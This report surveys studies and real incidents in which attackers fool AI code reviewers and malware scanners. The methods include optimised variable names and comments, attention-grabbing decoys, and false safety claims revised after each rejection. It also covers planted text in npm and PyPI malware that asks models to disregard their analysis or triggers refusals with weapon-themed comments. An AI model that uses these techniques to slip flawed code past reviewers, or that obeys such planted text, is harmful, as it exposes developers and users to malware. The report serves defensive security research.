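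For renaming, searched-for variable names clearly outperformed random ones only when the search ran on the target model itself. Random names succeeded in 7% to 30% of cases, depending on the model, and names found using the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 1% to 35%. Variable names can contain only letters, digits and underscores, which leaves less room for a string that misleads many models at once. When the search ran on the target, renaming hid 85% of CodeAstra's detections and 93% of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's.

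One crude method, which needed no search, was to add a comment containing the expected answer in the format the model had been told to use. This succeeded in 55% to 99% of cases. Sun and colleagues left it out of their main results because it exploits the answer format rather than the model's reading of the code.

### Why transfer threatens closed models

Keeping GPT-4o's weights secret did little to protect it, because strings prepared on the open 14-billion-parameter model made it miss 87% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected. The attacker prepares these strings entirely on their own machine, so the provider can't detect the preparation. An attack that queries the target directly often needs more than 1,000 queries for one function, which a provider could notice or limit. A transferred string needs only one submission, and the attacker can reuse it on the next function.

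A likely reason the edits transfer is that models trained on much the same public code learn similar associations between words and labels. The size of the attacker's model also matters. Renaming strings from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights suppressed 6% to 7% of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's detections, while strings from the 14-billion-weight model suppressed 27%. These models all belong to the same family, which probably helps the attack, but Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which are outside it, were also badly affected.

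The attacker doesn't need to know the exact question the detector is asked, either. When Sun and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions with a one-line question, two of the edits still succeeded in over 97% of cases. Making GPT-4o's answers more random lowered the overall success rate of attacks against it only from 87% to 85%.

Keeping a model's weights secret offers some protection. Renaming made Qwen2.5-Coder 32B miss 27% of the vulnerabilities it had detected when the new names came from the smaller model, and 93% when the search ran on the target itself. This gap makes the result for GPT-5-mini hard to interpret, because researchers outside OpenAI can't run the search on it. Sun and colleagues instead prepared names on the stronger 32B model, but success against GPT-5-mini rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%. They conclude that a weak source model doesn't explain GPT-5-mini's resistance.

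Their own results for other models show that low transfer does not always mean a model is robust. With transferred names alone, the attack success rate against CodeAstra was 4.7%, which would have made it seem safer than GPT-5-mini, but a direct search raised the rate to 85.4%. Transferred comments hid 4% of StarCoder2's detections, while comments optimised on StarCoder2 hid 70%. A model with low transfer may be robust, or its weaknesses may only differ from those of the model on which the attacker prepared the names or comments.

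A direct search is sometimes the weaker attack. For comment edits on Llama 3.1, it succeeded 42% of the time, against 65% for the transferred string. Sun and colleagues suggest that the search gets stuck on some kinds of edit. An attacker with the weights could try both strings, so neither set of results shows the worst case.

### Does the edited program still work?

An edit that breaks the program is useless to the attacker. Sun and colleagues tested whether edited code still compiles, using 1,434 vulnerable functions that compile on their own. All 1,434 still compiled after the comment, preprocessor and dead-branch edits, and 1,303 (90.9%) did after renaming. The rest failed because the new name clashed with one from a standard library, and Sun and colleagues counted them as failed attacks. They didn't run the functions, because code cut out of its project usually can't run, but adding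 comments, unused macros or branches that never execute is very unlikely to change the program's behaviour.

Edits to the working parts of a program need a stricter check. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite programs according to 19 rules, such as turning an `if` into a `switch` or adding a level of nesting. Of the rewritten programs, 97.2% compiled and 91.9% passed their unit tests, so an attacker who uses a language model for the edits must still check the results. The attack succeeded in up to 81.5% of cases against six small code models that the researchers had trained to detect vulnerabilities.

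### Would a reviewer notice?

The optimised strings often look like gibberish, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a style checker or a project's naming rules might catch them. A maintainer who saw one in a pull request would probably ask about it. The reported success rates therefore apply to automated checks without human review.

In *NatGVD*, Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025) looked for edits that a developer might plausibly have made. They turned `for` loops into `while` loops, reversed conditions and swapped the branches, and split long expressions into steps. Developers in their user study found the results natural. The targeted detectors read a program as a graph of how its statements and values depend on each other, and these edits change that graph. The attacker saw only the detector's verdict, with no probabilities. The edits hid between 33% and 53% of the vulnerabilities that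 three graph networks had correctly detected, and 13% of those detected by UniXcoder, a language model whose training included the structure of code. Repeating the same edit throughout a function often worked less well than making it once.

The same edits succeeded in only about 2% of cases against LineVul, a detector that reads code as plain text. Other edits can still fool text-based detectors. LineVul builds on the language model CodeBERT, and *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a 75% success rate against a CodeBERT detector trained on the same collection, BigVul. Its attack combines renaming with structural edits. One search looks for names and another for changes to loops and conditions, both guided by the drop in the model's confidence. When one search stalls, it continues from the best program the other has found. Across three small models and three datasets, the attack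 succeeded in 75% to 97% of cases, on average about 26 percentage points more than earlier attacks that only renamed variables or only inserted dead code. Its stated goal is a wrong label in either direction, so these rates don't measure missed flaws alone.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe an attack called Flashboom in *Make a Feint to the East While Attacking in the West*. The attack exploits attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some parts of its input more heavily than others. Their program searches a large body of ordinary code for functions that receive unusually high attention and inserts one as a decoy near the real flaw. In a small study with 36 developers, none detected the decoys, even with GitHub Copilot's help, while about three quarters recognised cruder tricks such as misleading comments or renamed variables.

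### Models that read more than one function

Sun and colleagues tested the models on single functions of limited length, without the rest of the project. A model in this setup can't check whether the function's callers have already checked its input, and it has no tools to test for suspected bugs. The tests also didn't include a human reviewer or a static analyser working alongside the model. All three collections of code were public before the tests, so some models may have been trained on the functions.

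The Flashboom tests come somewhat closer to everyday use because they used whole smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The prompt also helped the models by including the unaltered contract and an explanation of its flaw. An attack succeeded if a model that had reported at least one vulnerability in a contract reported none after the decoy was added. This happened in 17% to 83% of cases for four open models, and in 26 of 27 cases for CodeLlama, which had detected little to begin with. Random functions used as decoys succeeded in 0% to 33% of cases, so the choice of decoy mattered here as well.

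The best decoy prepared on an open model made GPT-4o miss the vulnerability in 55% of cases, but decoys transferred erratically. Li, Li and colleagues report results against GPT-4o for the three best decoys from each of five open models, and 11 of those 15 decoys worked in less than 5% of cases. They also tested Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4o, on a contract for a two-player game in which one player could copy the other's move. Copilot found this flaw and six other issues in the original code. With the decoy present, it listed ten issues but missed the flaw. A single contract doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that a reviewer can report many issues and still miss the important one.

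### Do newer models resist better?

GPT-5-mini is the newest of the six models that Sun and colleagues tested, and the only one designed to reason before it answers. Either fact could explain its better result, as could differences in training that OpenAI hasn't published. The study can't separate these explanations because it included only one model of this kind. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was less resistant to transferred strings than the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2.

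The other studies don't establish a trend from older to newer models, because their success rates come from different edits, datasets and definitions of success. HogVul, NatGVD and AdvCodeGen also attacked models with at most a few billion weights, and the newest model Flashboom attacked was GPT-4o.

Some newer attacks use familiar-looking code instead of a meaningless string. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) describes code that closely resembles a well-known routine but contains a small bug, which a model misses because it processes the code as the usual routine. According to the paper, such code misleads several models across programming languages, even when the prompt warns of the trick. A model trained on more code might be more likely to make this mistake.

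More elaborate detectors have failed as well. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) used false comments, revised after each response, to defeat four detectors in over 90% of cases. One of these detectors looks up similar known flaws, and another has several agents debate the verdict. All four ran on small Qwen models, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, so the result shows that extra structure around an older model isn't enough. It doesn't show how the frontier models of late 2026 would do, particularly inside tools that can run the code. GPT-5-mini's 56% is a weak guide to their performance and could err in either direction. Later models may well resist these strings better, but the strings were prepared for a different model, and an adaptive attacker would keep revising them.

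## Can false comments and descriptions make an AI reviewer drop a correct finding?

A false claim that code is safe can make an AI reviewer drop a correct finding. In studies published in 2026, how often this happened ranged from almost never to almost always. The results differ largely because some attackers wrote the claim once, while others rewrote it after each rejection.

Such a claim is ordinary prose that a person could read and believe, unlike the meaningless optimised strings in the previous section. In the file library, for example, an attacker might write in a comment that another part of the program has already checked the file name. The attacker doesn't need access to a model's weights to write this, and a style checker is unlikely to flag it.

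A reviewer can't simply ignore these statements, because many of them are true. If the rest of the library really does check the name, a report about the function is a false positive. Bayes' rule shows how much a claim should count. Write V for "the function is vulnerable", S for "the function is safe" and C for the claim. Then

odds of V after reading C = odds of V from the code alone × P(C | V) / P(C | S).

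Suppose the code alone suggests odds of 4 to 1 that a function is vulnerable, a probability of 80%. If honest programmers attach a claim of safety to 20% of safe functions and 2% of vulnerable ones, the claim is a tenth as common in vulnerable functions, so seeing it lowers the odds to 0.4 to 1 and the probability to 29%. But if the vulnerable functions come from attackers who always add the claim, it is five times as common in vulnerable functions, and seeing it raises the odds to 20 to 1 and the probability to 95%. These numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't do this calculation, but experiments have found both effects.

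### Comments written in advance

The best evidence that AI reviewers resist false comments is Thornton's (2026) *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*. Thornton wrote 100 code samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, typically 15 to 60 lines long, each with one known vulnerability. Each sample had several versions that differed only in their comments. Some versions had no comments, while others falsely claimed that a security team had approved the code or that a protection elsewhere made it safe. Eight models, ranging from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to an open model with 16 billion weights, reviewed the samples in a total of 9,366 evaluations.

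Without comments, the five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities, and the three open models found 53% to 72%. With the main set of false comments, detection rose by up to 5 percentage points or fell by up to 4, depending on the model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

The significance test looks only at samples where the comments changed the result. Perplexity's Sonar Pro had the largest fall. It missed five vulnerabilities only when the comments were present and two only when they were absent. If the comments had no effect, each of these seven changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

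2 × (21 + 7 + 1) / 2⁷ ≈ 0.45.

This test could miss small effects. Even if the comments had hidden five vulnerabilities and revealed none, the p-value would be 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results are therefore evidence against a large average effect on these samples, but not against one of a few percentage points.

An average can also hide individual missed vulnerabilities. With the false comments, Llama 3.3 missed 12 vulnerabilities that it had found without them, but it also found 11 that it had previously missed. An attack success rate counts only the new misses, so it would be 12 out of 72, or 17%. But Thornton ran each combination once, and the similar numbers of new misses and new finds suggest that most of these changes were random variation between runs. The five commercial models had 14 new misses in total, three of them on one Java sample.

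The scoring may have hidden some successful attacks. A program counted a vulnerability as found if the model's response contained at least one keyword from a list. A false comment may contain one of those keywords, so a model that repeated the comment and declared the code safe could still be counted as finding the vulnerability. A check of 14 responses found one that repeated a comment in this way. This error can occur only when a comment supplies the keyword, so it may not cancel out across versions of the code, although Thornton argues that scoring errors do because the same keywords apply to every version.

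On 30 of the samples, Thornton also tried more elaborate comments, such as invented sign-offs by named reviewers and references to real security standards. These worked no better than the simpler comments. An apparent rise in detection came from the choice of samples, which were easier than the rest and included none in Java, the language on which the models did worst.

### Notices to AI in malicious scripts

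Some people already use false comments against real detectors. Cloudflare runs customers' scripts, called Workers, on its network and uses language models to help detect abuse. In March 2026, its researchers noticed a surge in scripts that carried VPN and proxy traffic. One contained thousands of lines of repetitive comments in several languages, addressed to AI systems and meant to make the script look harmless.

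Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes the experiment that followed. The researchers inserted similar notices into 100 scripts they had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, and made 18,400 calls to seven unnamed models. Without the notices, the models detected 67% of the scripts on average.

A few notices helped the attacker against some models. The share of scripts that one of the cheaper models flagged fell from 90% to 67% when a script contained up to 20 notices. Large numbers often had the opposite effect. With 1,000 notices, another cheap model flagged 91% of the scripts, and the share flagged by one of the more advanced models rose from 67% to 76%. This fits the second case in the calculation above, since an honest programmer has little reason to tell an AI 1,000 times that a script is safe.

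Cloudflare puts more emphasis on the proportion of comments in the file. Detection averaged 53% when comments made up less than 1% of a file and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. File size could explain much of this difference. The models detected nearly all scripts under 500 KB but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 MB, whatever the comments said. Twenty notices of 100 bytes each would make up about 9% of a 20 KB script but less than 0.1% of a 3 MB one. The group with under 1% comments therefore probably contained more of the large files, which the models tended to miss.

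A fairer test would compare each script with its own unaltered version. The results for the cheap model that fell from 90% to 67% are closer to this because they cover the same scripts with and without notices. In at least one size range, a moderate number of notices raised detection by 4.9 points.

Malicious code was harder to detect in large scripts for two reasons. The models' input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB of text, so none could read a script of more than 3 MB in full, and the researchers had to shorten 47 scripts. The models also missed malicious code that did fit when thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded it. These results suggest that an attacker gains more from bundling a large library with the script than from adding false comments.

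### Fewer reports or fewer correct findings?

A reviewer's detection rate can fall without the reviewer dropping correct findings. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 files that developers had patched. They prompted the models about each file in five ways, from a neutral question to a firm statement that a particular type of vulnerability was present or absent. The table compares the neutral question with the firm statement that the vulnerability was absent.

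| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, told "safe" | Patched files flagged, neutral | Patched files flagged, told "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
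| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

When told that the code was safe, every model flagged fewer vulnerable files, but its reports on patched files fell even more. Most of the models had flagged nearly every file when asked the neutral question, so many of the lost reports were of little use. However, about a quarter of the 240 reports on patched files that the researchers checked by hand pointed to other real bugs.

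The researchers also checked whether the models had named the right vulnerability. With the neutral question, Opus 4.5 did so in 54.0% of its reports on vulnerable files and Sonnet 4.5 in 42.4%. With the false assurance, these shares rose to 61.5% and 58.5%. Both models made fewer reports, but they did not make fewer correct findings overall. Multiplied by the detection rates, the shares mean that Opus found the right flaw in 52% of all vulnerable files with the neutral question and 55% with the assurance, and Sonnet in 41% and 44%. GPT-4o-mini named the right flaw in only 8 of the 247 files after the assurance.

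*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports a similar result from Shahriar and colleagues, who added details such as who wrote a function or what an earlier automated analysis had concluded. The details affected all eight models tested, mainly by changing how readily the models flagged code rather than by making them worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code. The odds calculation predicts this if a claim counts equally for both kinds of code. The claim then lowers the odds that a function is vulnerable by the same factor for every function, so some fall below the threshold for a report while their order stays the same.

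A reviewer that is less willing to flag code is still dangerous in a security gate. But this experiment put the false assurance in the question to the model. An outside attacker controls the comments and description of a proposed change, but not normally that question.

### Claims that a reviewer cannot check

Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, tested how a change's description affects its chances of approval. They reversed 150 real security fixes, so that each proposed change brought back an old vulnerability, and paired each one with 15 different misleading descriptions. The eight AI reviewers could read and search the project but couldn't run its code, and their instructions didn't mention security.

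Melo and colleagues kept 1,062 of the resulting 2,250 proposals, those that at least one of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, had approved. The results therefore apply to difficult cases and can't be read as overall rejection rates. The selection also puts those two models, which are among the eight reviewers, at a disadvantage, because every remaining proposal had already fooled at least one of them.

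The three strongest reviewers, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5, rejected about 70% or more of the proposals under every description. The weaker ones rejected less than 40% under the most effective descriptions, which cited something the reviewer couldn't check, such as an earlier approval or a need to stay compatible with another package. Claims worked less well when the change contradicted them. For instance, if a description listed edits to ten files, a reviewer could see that most of those files hadn't changed.

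GLM-5 is the clearest example of a description outweighing the code. It did worst when the description cited an earlier approval. Of the changes it approved for this reason, it rejected over 80% when the same code came with other descriptions. Each reviewer saw each proposal only once, so random variation may explain some of these reversals.

Appeals to urgency had less predictable effects. Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of the proposals that described customers suffering from an outage, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%. Opus 4.7 called the proposal deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%, although it was among the most reliable at rejecting the changes.

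A reviewer may reject code without identifying the security risk. For use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, Opus 4.7 gave the security problem as its reason in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%. Both did so in more than 80% of cases for flaws that let an attacker alter a database query. Melo and colleagues found that reviewers often recognised a memory error as a bug but didn't explain how an attacker could use it.

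The benchmark shows which misleading descriptions work best, but it doesn't test the changes without a description, so we can't tell how many the reviewers would have rejected on the code alone.

### Revising the description after each rejection

Alexopoulos and colleagues included that missing comparison in a second experiment. They reversed the fixes for 33 vulnerabilities in isolated copies of 20 real projects and submitted the changes to two widely used review tools. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the changes, using each project's own instructions, and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, reviewed the other 16. When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. The three that CodeRabbit approved exposed a bug in its review process, which the researchers reported to the company.

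The researchers next tried eight combinations of standard phrases on every change. The phrases claimed expert authority, asserted that the code was correct or misstated its purpose. They reversed none of Claude Code's 16 rejections and one of CodeRabbit's 13, but CodeRabbit rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. Claude Code also rejected one change that it had approved with the plain description, when the new description claimed to add a protection that the code removed. These results agree with Thornton's.

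When a language model wrote a description for each change and revised it in response to the reviewer's objections, the tools approved 32 of the 33 changes within ten revisions (all 17 for Claude Code and 15 of 16 for CodeRabbit). Four of the 32 had already passed with the plain description, so the attack reversed 28 of 29 rejections. Claude Code needed no more than four revisions for any change, and each round cost less than $2 on average. In one case, the description contained a false mathematical proof that the change was safe, and the reviewer rated the change's security 10 out of 10.

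Further tests show that luck doesn't explain these results. When the researchers resubmitted the rejected changes ten times each with the plain description, Claude Code approved them in 7 of 160 reviews and CodeRabbit in 11 of 130, and most changes never passed. With the revised descriptions that had succeeded, changes passed 76% of repeat reviews by Claude Code and 66% of those by CodeRabbit. When the researchers removed the descriptions, commit messages and comments, the tools approved only the four changes that had passed at the start.

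Using the reviewer's objections to revise descriptions also worked better than just making more attempts. The researchers generated ten new descriptions for each of the 17 changes that had needed revision, without using any feedback. At least one description succeeded for 7 of the changes, but none of the successful descriptions passed all five repeat reviews.

Only one change never got past CodeRabbit. It let an attacker run code through a function called `eval`, and CodeRabbit flagged the call after every revision, whatever the description claimed. Alexopoulos and colleagues attribute this to CodeRabbit's simpler reasoning. A reviewer that always flags a risky function is harder to mislead, but it will also flag safe calls to that function.

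Revising false comments also makes them far more effective. Wu and Nita-Rotaru defeated four detectors with revised comments, but a single fixed comment reversed only 3% to 17% of the detectors' correct findings.

### Why the results differ

Newer reviewers that can run the code may be much harder to persuade. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 reviewers on 159 real vulnerabilities. False comments won approval in 1.3% of cases with each reviewer. Revised descriptions won approval in 8.2% of cases with Sonnet 5 and 1.3% with GPT-5.5, and revised code did so in 20.8% and 15.7%, respectively.

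| Study | Reviewing models | Did the attacker revise the text? | Code under review | Could the reviewer run it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Eight, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | No | 100 short synthetic samples | No | Detection rose by up to 5 points or fell by up to 4 |
| Cloudflare | Seven, unnamed | No | 100 real malicious or abusive scripts | No | Effect varied by model and number of comments |
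| Melo and colleagues | Eight, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | No | 1,062 proposals to restore old flaws in real projects | No | Best three rejected about 70% or more under every description; weaker ones fell below 40% |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude 4.5 models; CodeRabbit | Yes, up to 10 times | 33 restored flaws in 20 real projects | Claude Code could not; CodeRabbit ran text searches | 28 of 29 rejections reversed |
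| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Small Qwen models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Yes, up to 5 rounds | C and C++ functions | No | 91% to 100% of correct findings reversed |
| Gong and colleagues | Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 | Yes, up to 5 submissions | 159 real vulnerabilities in working projects | Yes | 1.3% approved with false comments; 8.2% and 1.3% with revised descriptions |

Revision is the best-supported explanation, because two studies tested fixed and revised text against the same reviewers. In both, fixed text had little effect and revised text succeeded nearly every time. The comments in Thornton's study never changed in response to a review, so its results are compatible with the high success rates in other studies. Thornton acknowledges that an attacker could refine the comments against a particular model.

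The studies' different measures of success widen the gap. When an attacker can revise the text, the attack counts as a success if any attempt works. Thornton's main comparison instead used one false version of each sample and weighed gains against losses. The same reviewer would look less secure by the first measure, which is also more relevant to a defender who faces determined attackers.

The choice of model also matters. Melo and colleagues gave all eight reviewers the same proposals, and the strongest models rejected far more of them than the others did. But Thornton's comments had no more effect on the weak open models than on the commercial ones. Weak models find fewer flaws, but they aren't more easily misled by every kind of false comment.

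The type of code may explain part of the difference. Thornton's samples were short, and static analysers could find every flaw in them, so the code usually contained the evidence. A change that removes a check from a large project is harder to judge, because another part of the project might make the check unnecessary. False claims would then be more likely to succeed. However, some of Thornton's comments cited protections outside the sample, which the models couldn't verify, and those comments still failed. No study in the table tested the same claim on both short samples and whole projects.

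The effect of letting a reviewer run the code is harder to isolate. Revised descriptions succeeded against all 17 of the Claude Code reviews that Alexopoulos and colleagues ran, but in only 8.2% of cases against the Sonnet 5 reviewer that Gong and colleagues tested. Gong and colleagues' limit of five submissions doesn't explain the difference, because all 17 had succeeded within five. Their reviewer could run the code, but it also used a newer model, followed different instructions and was tested on different vulnerabilities. Any of these differences could have made it more resistant. To measure the effect of running the code, researchers would need to give one model the same changes with and without permission to run them.

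It is also unclear how much the attacker's choice of model matters. In the Claude Code tests, the same model wrote the descriptions and reviewed the changes, which may have made its arguments unusually persuasive to the reviewer. Alexopoulos and colleagues did not test other pairings. They expect human reviewers would find the descriptions suspicious, but they did not test this either.

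## What have malware authors done to AI package scanners?

Malware authors have put text in packages to try to make AI scanners either approve the code or refuse to read further. Security companies have documented attempts at both, but none has shown that such text got a package past a scanner in real use.

### A sentence in an unused variable

The npm package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 posed as a TypeScript version of a popular add-on for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. It had a copy of the real add-on's README but no checking rules. When a developer installed it, a script collected the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker.

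Version 1.2.1 also contained a sentence, stored in a variable, with a request that an AI model disregard what it knew and a claim that the code was legitimate and tested. The program never used the variable, so the sentence could only affect someone or something reading the code. The security company Koi had trained the package scanner it sells to look for attempts to manipulate AI tools, and this sentence triggered the scanner.

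A project called OpenSSF Package Analysis had identified version 1.1.6 of the package as malicious on 20 February 2024, nearly two years before Koi reported its find. The harmful code went back to version 1.1.3. But npm left the package available, and the attacker kept publishing new versions. By the time of Koi's report, the package had almost 17,000 downloads, and no vulnerability database had flagged version 1.2.1.

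Those downloads aren't evidence that the sentence fooled an AI scanner. The databases had recorded only the version that OpenSSF flagged, and npm hadn't acted on the warning, which is enough to explain why developers could still install the package. Koi says it doesn't know whether the sentence has fooled any tool.

### Text about forbidden weapons

The next cases involve Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that steals developers' credentials. Many versions are worms that spread themselves by using the stolen credentials to publish infected packages. Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) dates the first wave to September 2025. On 12 May 2026, the group behind the early waves published the worm's source code, so anyone could have launched the waves that followed.

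Two waves followed in June. The first, usually called Miasma, began on npm on 1 June, when attackers compromised at least 32 packages that Red Hat publishes for its cloud services, according to Unit 42. SecurityWeek reports that researchers had counted at least 57 affected npm packages and more than 300 malicious versions by 5 June. The second, Hades, targeted PyPI, the main registry for Python. SC Media reports that Socket announced 37 malicious files in 19 packages on 7 June and 23 more package versions on 8 June.

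The main malicious file in Hades packages began with a long comment. Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, examined this file in the ensmallen package. The comment filled the first 99 lines and imitated a request for help with making biological and nuclear weapons, and all the executable code was on line 101. Cohen found a similar opening in an npm package, and Dataminr found one in a Miasma sample. Not every package in the campaign had one. Zscaler ThreatLabz lists no text aimed at AI scanners for the Red Hat packages.

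The attackers probably wanted the model to refuse the request and stop reading the file as a result.

StepSecurity, a company that protects build servers, says instead that the comment in the same version of ensmallen told the model to ignore the disguised code and report the package as clean, much like the sentence that Koi found. Refusal is the better-supported aim, because Raj's description agrees with Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, which describes fake system instructions and text likely to trigger a refusal. Raj and StepSecurity also disagree about how the package launches the malware, so they may have examined different files.

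### How a refusal lets malware through

A scanner usually sends a language model instructions followed by the suspicious file. The model's provider may also run a safety filter, a separate program that checks the model's input and output. If the filter finds a forbidden subject, it cuts off the response and returns a refusal. The scanner then gets no verdict, even if the model could have recognised the malware.

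What happens next depends on the security gate. With a fail-open gate,

P(malware passes) = P(model answers "benign") + P(no answer).

In an invented example, a model normally catches 95 of 100 malicious packages and lets 5 through. The attacker then adds a comment that makes the filter block 60 of the 100, so those 60 get no verdict. If the model still catches 95% of the other 40, it flags 38 and wrongly clears 2. A fail-open gate lets through those 2 and the 60 without a verdict, or 62 in total. A gate that holds packages without a verdict lets through only 2, fewer than the original 5. The attack's success therefore depends on the gate as well as the model.

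This method is also easier for the attacker than falsely claiming that the code is safe, because a false claim must outweigh the evidence in the code. To cause a refusal, the attacker only needs to include text on a subject that the filter blocks, so a stricter filter makes the attack easier. A model that is better at reading code gives no protection if the filter ends the analysis first.

Cohen argues that the comment would work anywhere in the file if the filter checks the whole file at once. Putting it at the top matters for a coding agent or other tool that reads the file in order, because the tool may stop before it reaches any code. It also means that a scanner that cuts off the end of a large file, such as the roughly 5.4 MB one Raj examined, would still send the comment to the model.

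### JFrog's test of one file

Cohen works for JFrog, which sells package scanning. His report of 15 June 2026 describes giving the npm file to several models in the ways people normally use them: through chatbots and APIs, inside Claude Code and on a local machine.

The filter blocked the analysis in every setup that used Claude. The Gemini chatbot identified the malware, but Gemini's filter blocked the response when Cohen used the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and pointed out both the planted text and the disguised code.

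In the blocked cases, Cohen could see part of the model's response before it disappeared. The response had begun to describe the disguised code and the planted text. This supports his view that the filter stopped an analysis that was going well, and that the planted text had not deceived the model.

The test was small, and Cohen doesn't say which versions of the models he used or how many times he ran each one. He warns that the results will change as providers adjust their filters. He also doesn't report testing the same file without the opening text. Safety filters may react to malware as well as to weapons, so the malicious code alone might have triggered some of the refusals. The partial responses show when the filter acted, but not which part of the file triggered it.

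Cohen also did not test a company's working scanner. Such a scanner might remove comments before it sends a file to the model, or send the file in pieces, and either could change the result. His findings show that a scan could realistically fail because the model refuses, but they don't show how many scanners would fail this way or how many gates would treat the refusal as a pass.

### Cases since June

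The same ideas soon appeared in malware outside package registries. On 24 June, *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the research group SentinelLabs had found prompt injection in malware for Apple computers, and that the group linked this malware to North Korea. According to *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the aim was to make AI-assisted analysis show errors. This would be another way to stop a scanner from giving a useful answer.

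ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), published on 10 September, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloaded further malware, and one of its comments asked for help building a nuclear weapon, apparently to trigger a refusal, as in the Hades packages. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but doesn't report that the defences included one.

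ESET also mentions an npm package whose main file repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to reach the limit on how much text the model could read. This attack doesn't require a false claim or a forbidden subject. Large files also hid malicious code from the models in Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026).

The largest collection of cases comes from Talos, Cisco's security research group. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) counts 84 malware samples with text aimed at AI analysis, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. They belong to four families. The earliest, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top told AI models that they didn't need to analyse the file because it only generated prime numbers, but the script had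 no code to generate them.

### How researchers caught the packages

The planted text exposed the package that Koi found, but other warning signs were enough to expose the June packages. The npm package that Cohen studied supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe a library's data and don't need to run anything, yet it ran a script during installation. It also contained a command that decoded and ran a long disguised string. A static analyser can look for both signs.

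The six packages that Raj describes had a different giveaway, which was how they were published. On 8 June, the attackers uploaded all six in under a minute using Bun, a program for running JavaScript, instead of the usual Python publishing tools. None of the new versions matched a release in the projects' public repositories. Raj's company, Endor Labs, reported the packages to PyPI, which quarantined them between 3 and 23 minutes after publication.

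An AI system may have caught the first group of Hades packages. According to a summary of Socket's *Shai-Hulud Descends to Hades*, the company's AI malware detection identified the 37 files. It is unclear from the summary whether the system read the opening comments, but if it did, they failed to stop it. Socket also shows its AI scanner correctly describing a later package, langchain-core-mcp. That package didn't include the file that normally carries the comment, so the result doesn't show whether the comment affects the scanner.

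Socket expects the comment to work only against weak systems, such as those that send the start of a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted. It notes that fixed rules and checks on a program's behaviour still work. But the lack of a confirmed successful attack is weak evidence that no scanner has failed. A package that passed every scan would be discovered only if someone noticed it some other way, and a company whose scanner had failed would have little reason to announce it.

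When a scanner misses a package, planted text may not be the reason. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that four npm packages carrying a Shai-Hulud payload got through npm's publish-time scan in September 2026. The payload was identical to one that researchers had documented in May, so a simple comparison of file fingerprints would have found it. ITPro mentions no text aimed at AI. To show that such text caused a miss, a researcher would need to run the same scanner on the package with and without the text.

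Fetterman reports that in Talos's tests, the best techniques for planting text moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Because the figure covers only the best techniques, it doesn't estimate how often malware with planted text gets past scanners in general. It does suggest that fixed text, written without feedback from the scanner, can sometimes help the attacker.

Koi, Socket, JFrog, Endor Labs, StepSecurity, ESET and Cisco sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about new kinds of malware. Their descriptions of the malicious files are fairly reliable, since other researchers can check the files and several companies examined packages from the same campaign. Claims that a company's own product solves the problem deserve more caution. Koi's report, for example, ends with an invitation to book a demonstration.

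### Do real attackers need gradients?

None of these attackers is known to have used gradients. They wrote ordinary sentences, and some copied one. In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, Talos found its comment word for word in nine other scripts by at least four attackers. This gives sceptics a reason to doubt that the optimised strings in Sun and colleagues' experiments matter outside the laboratory.

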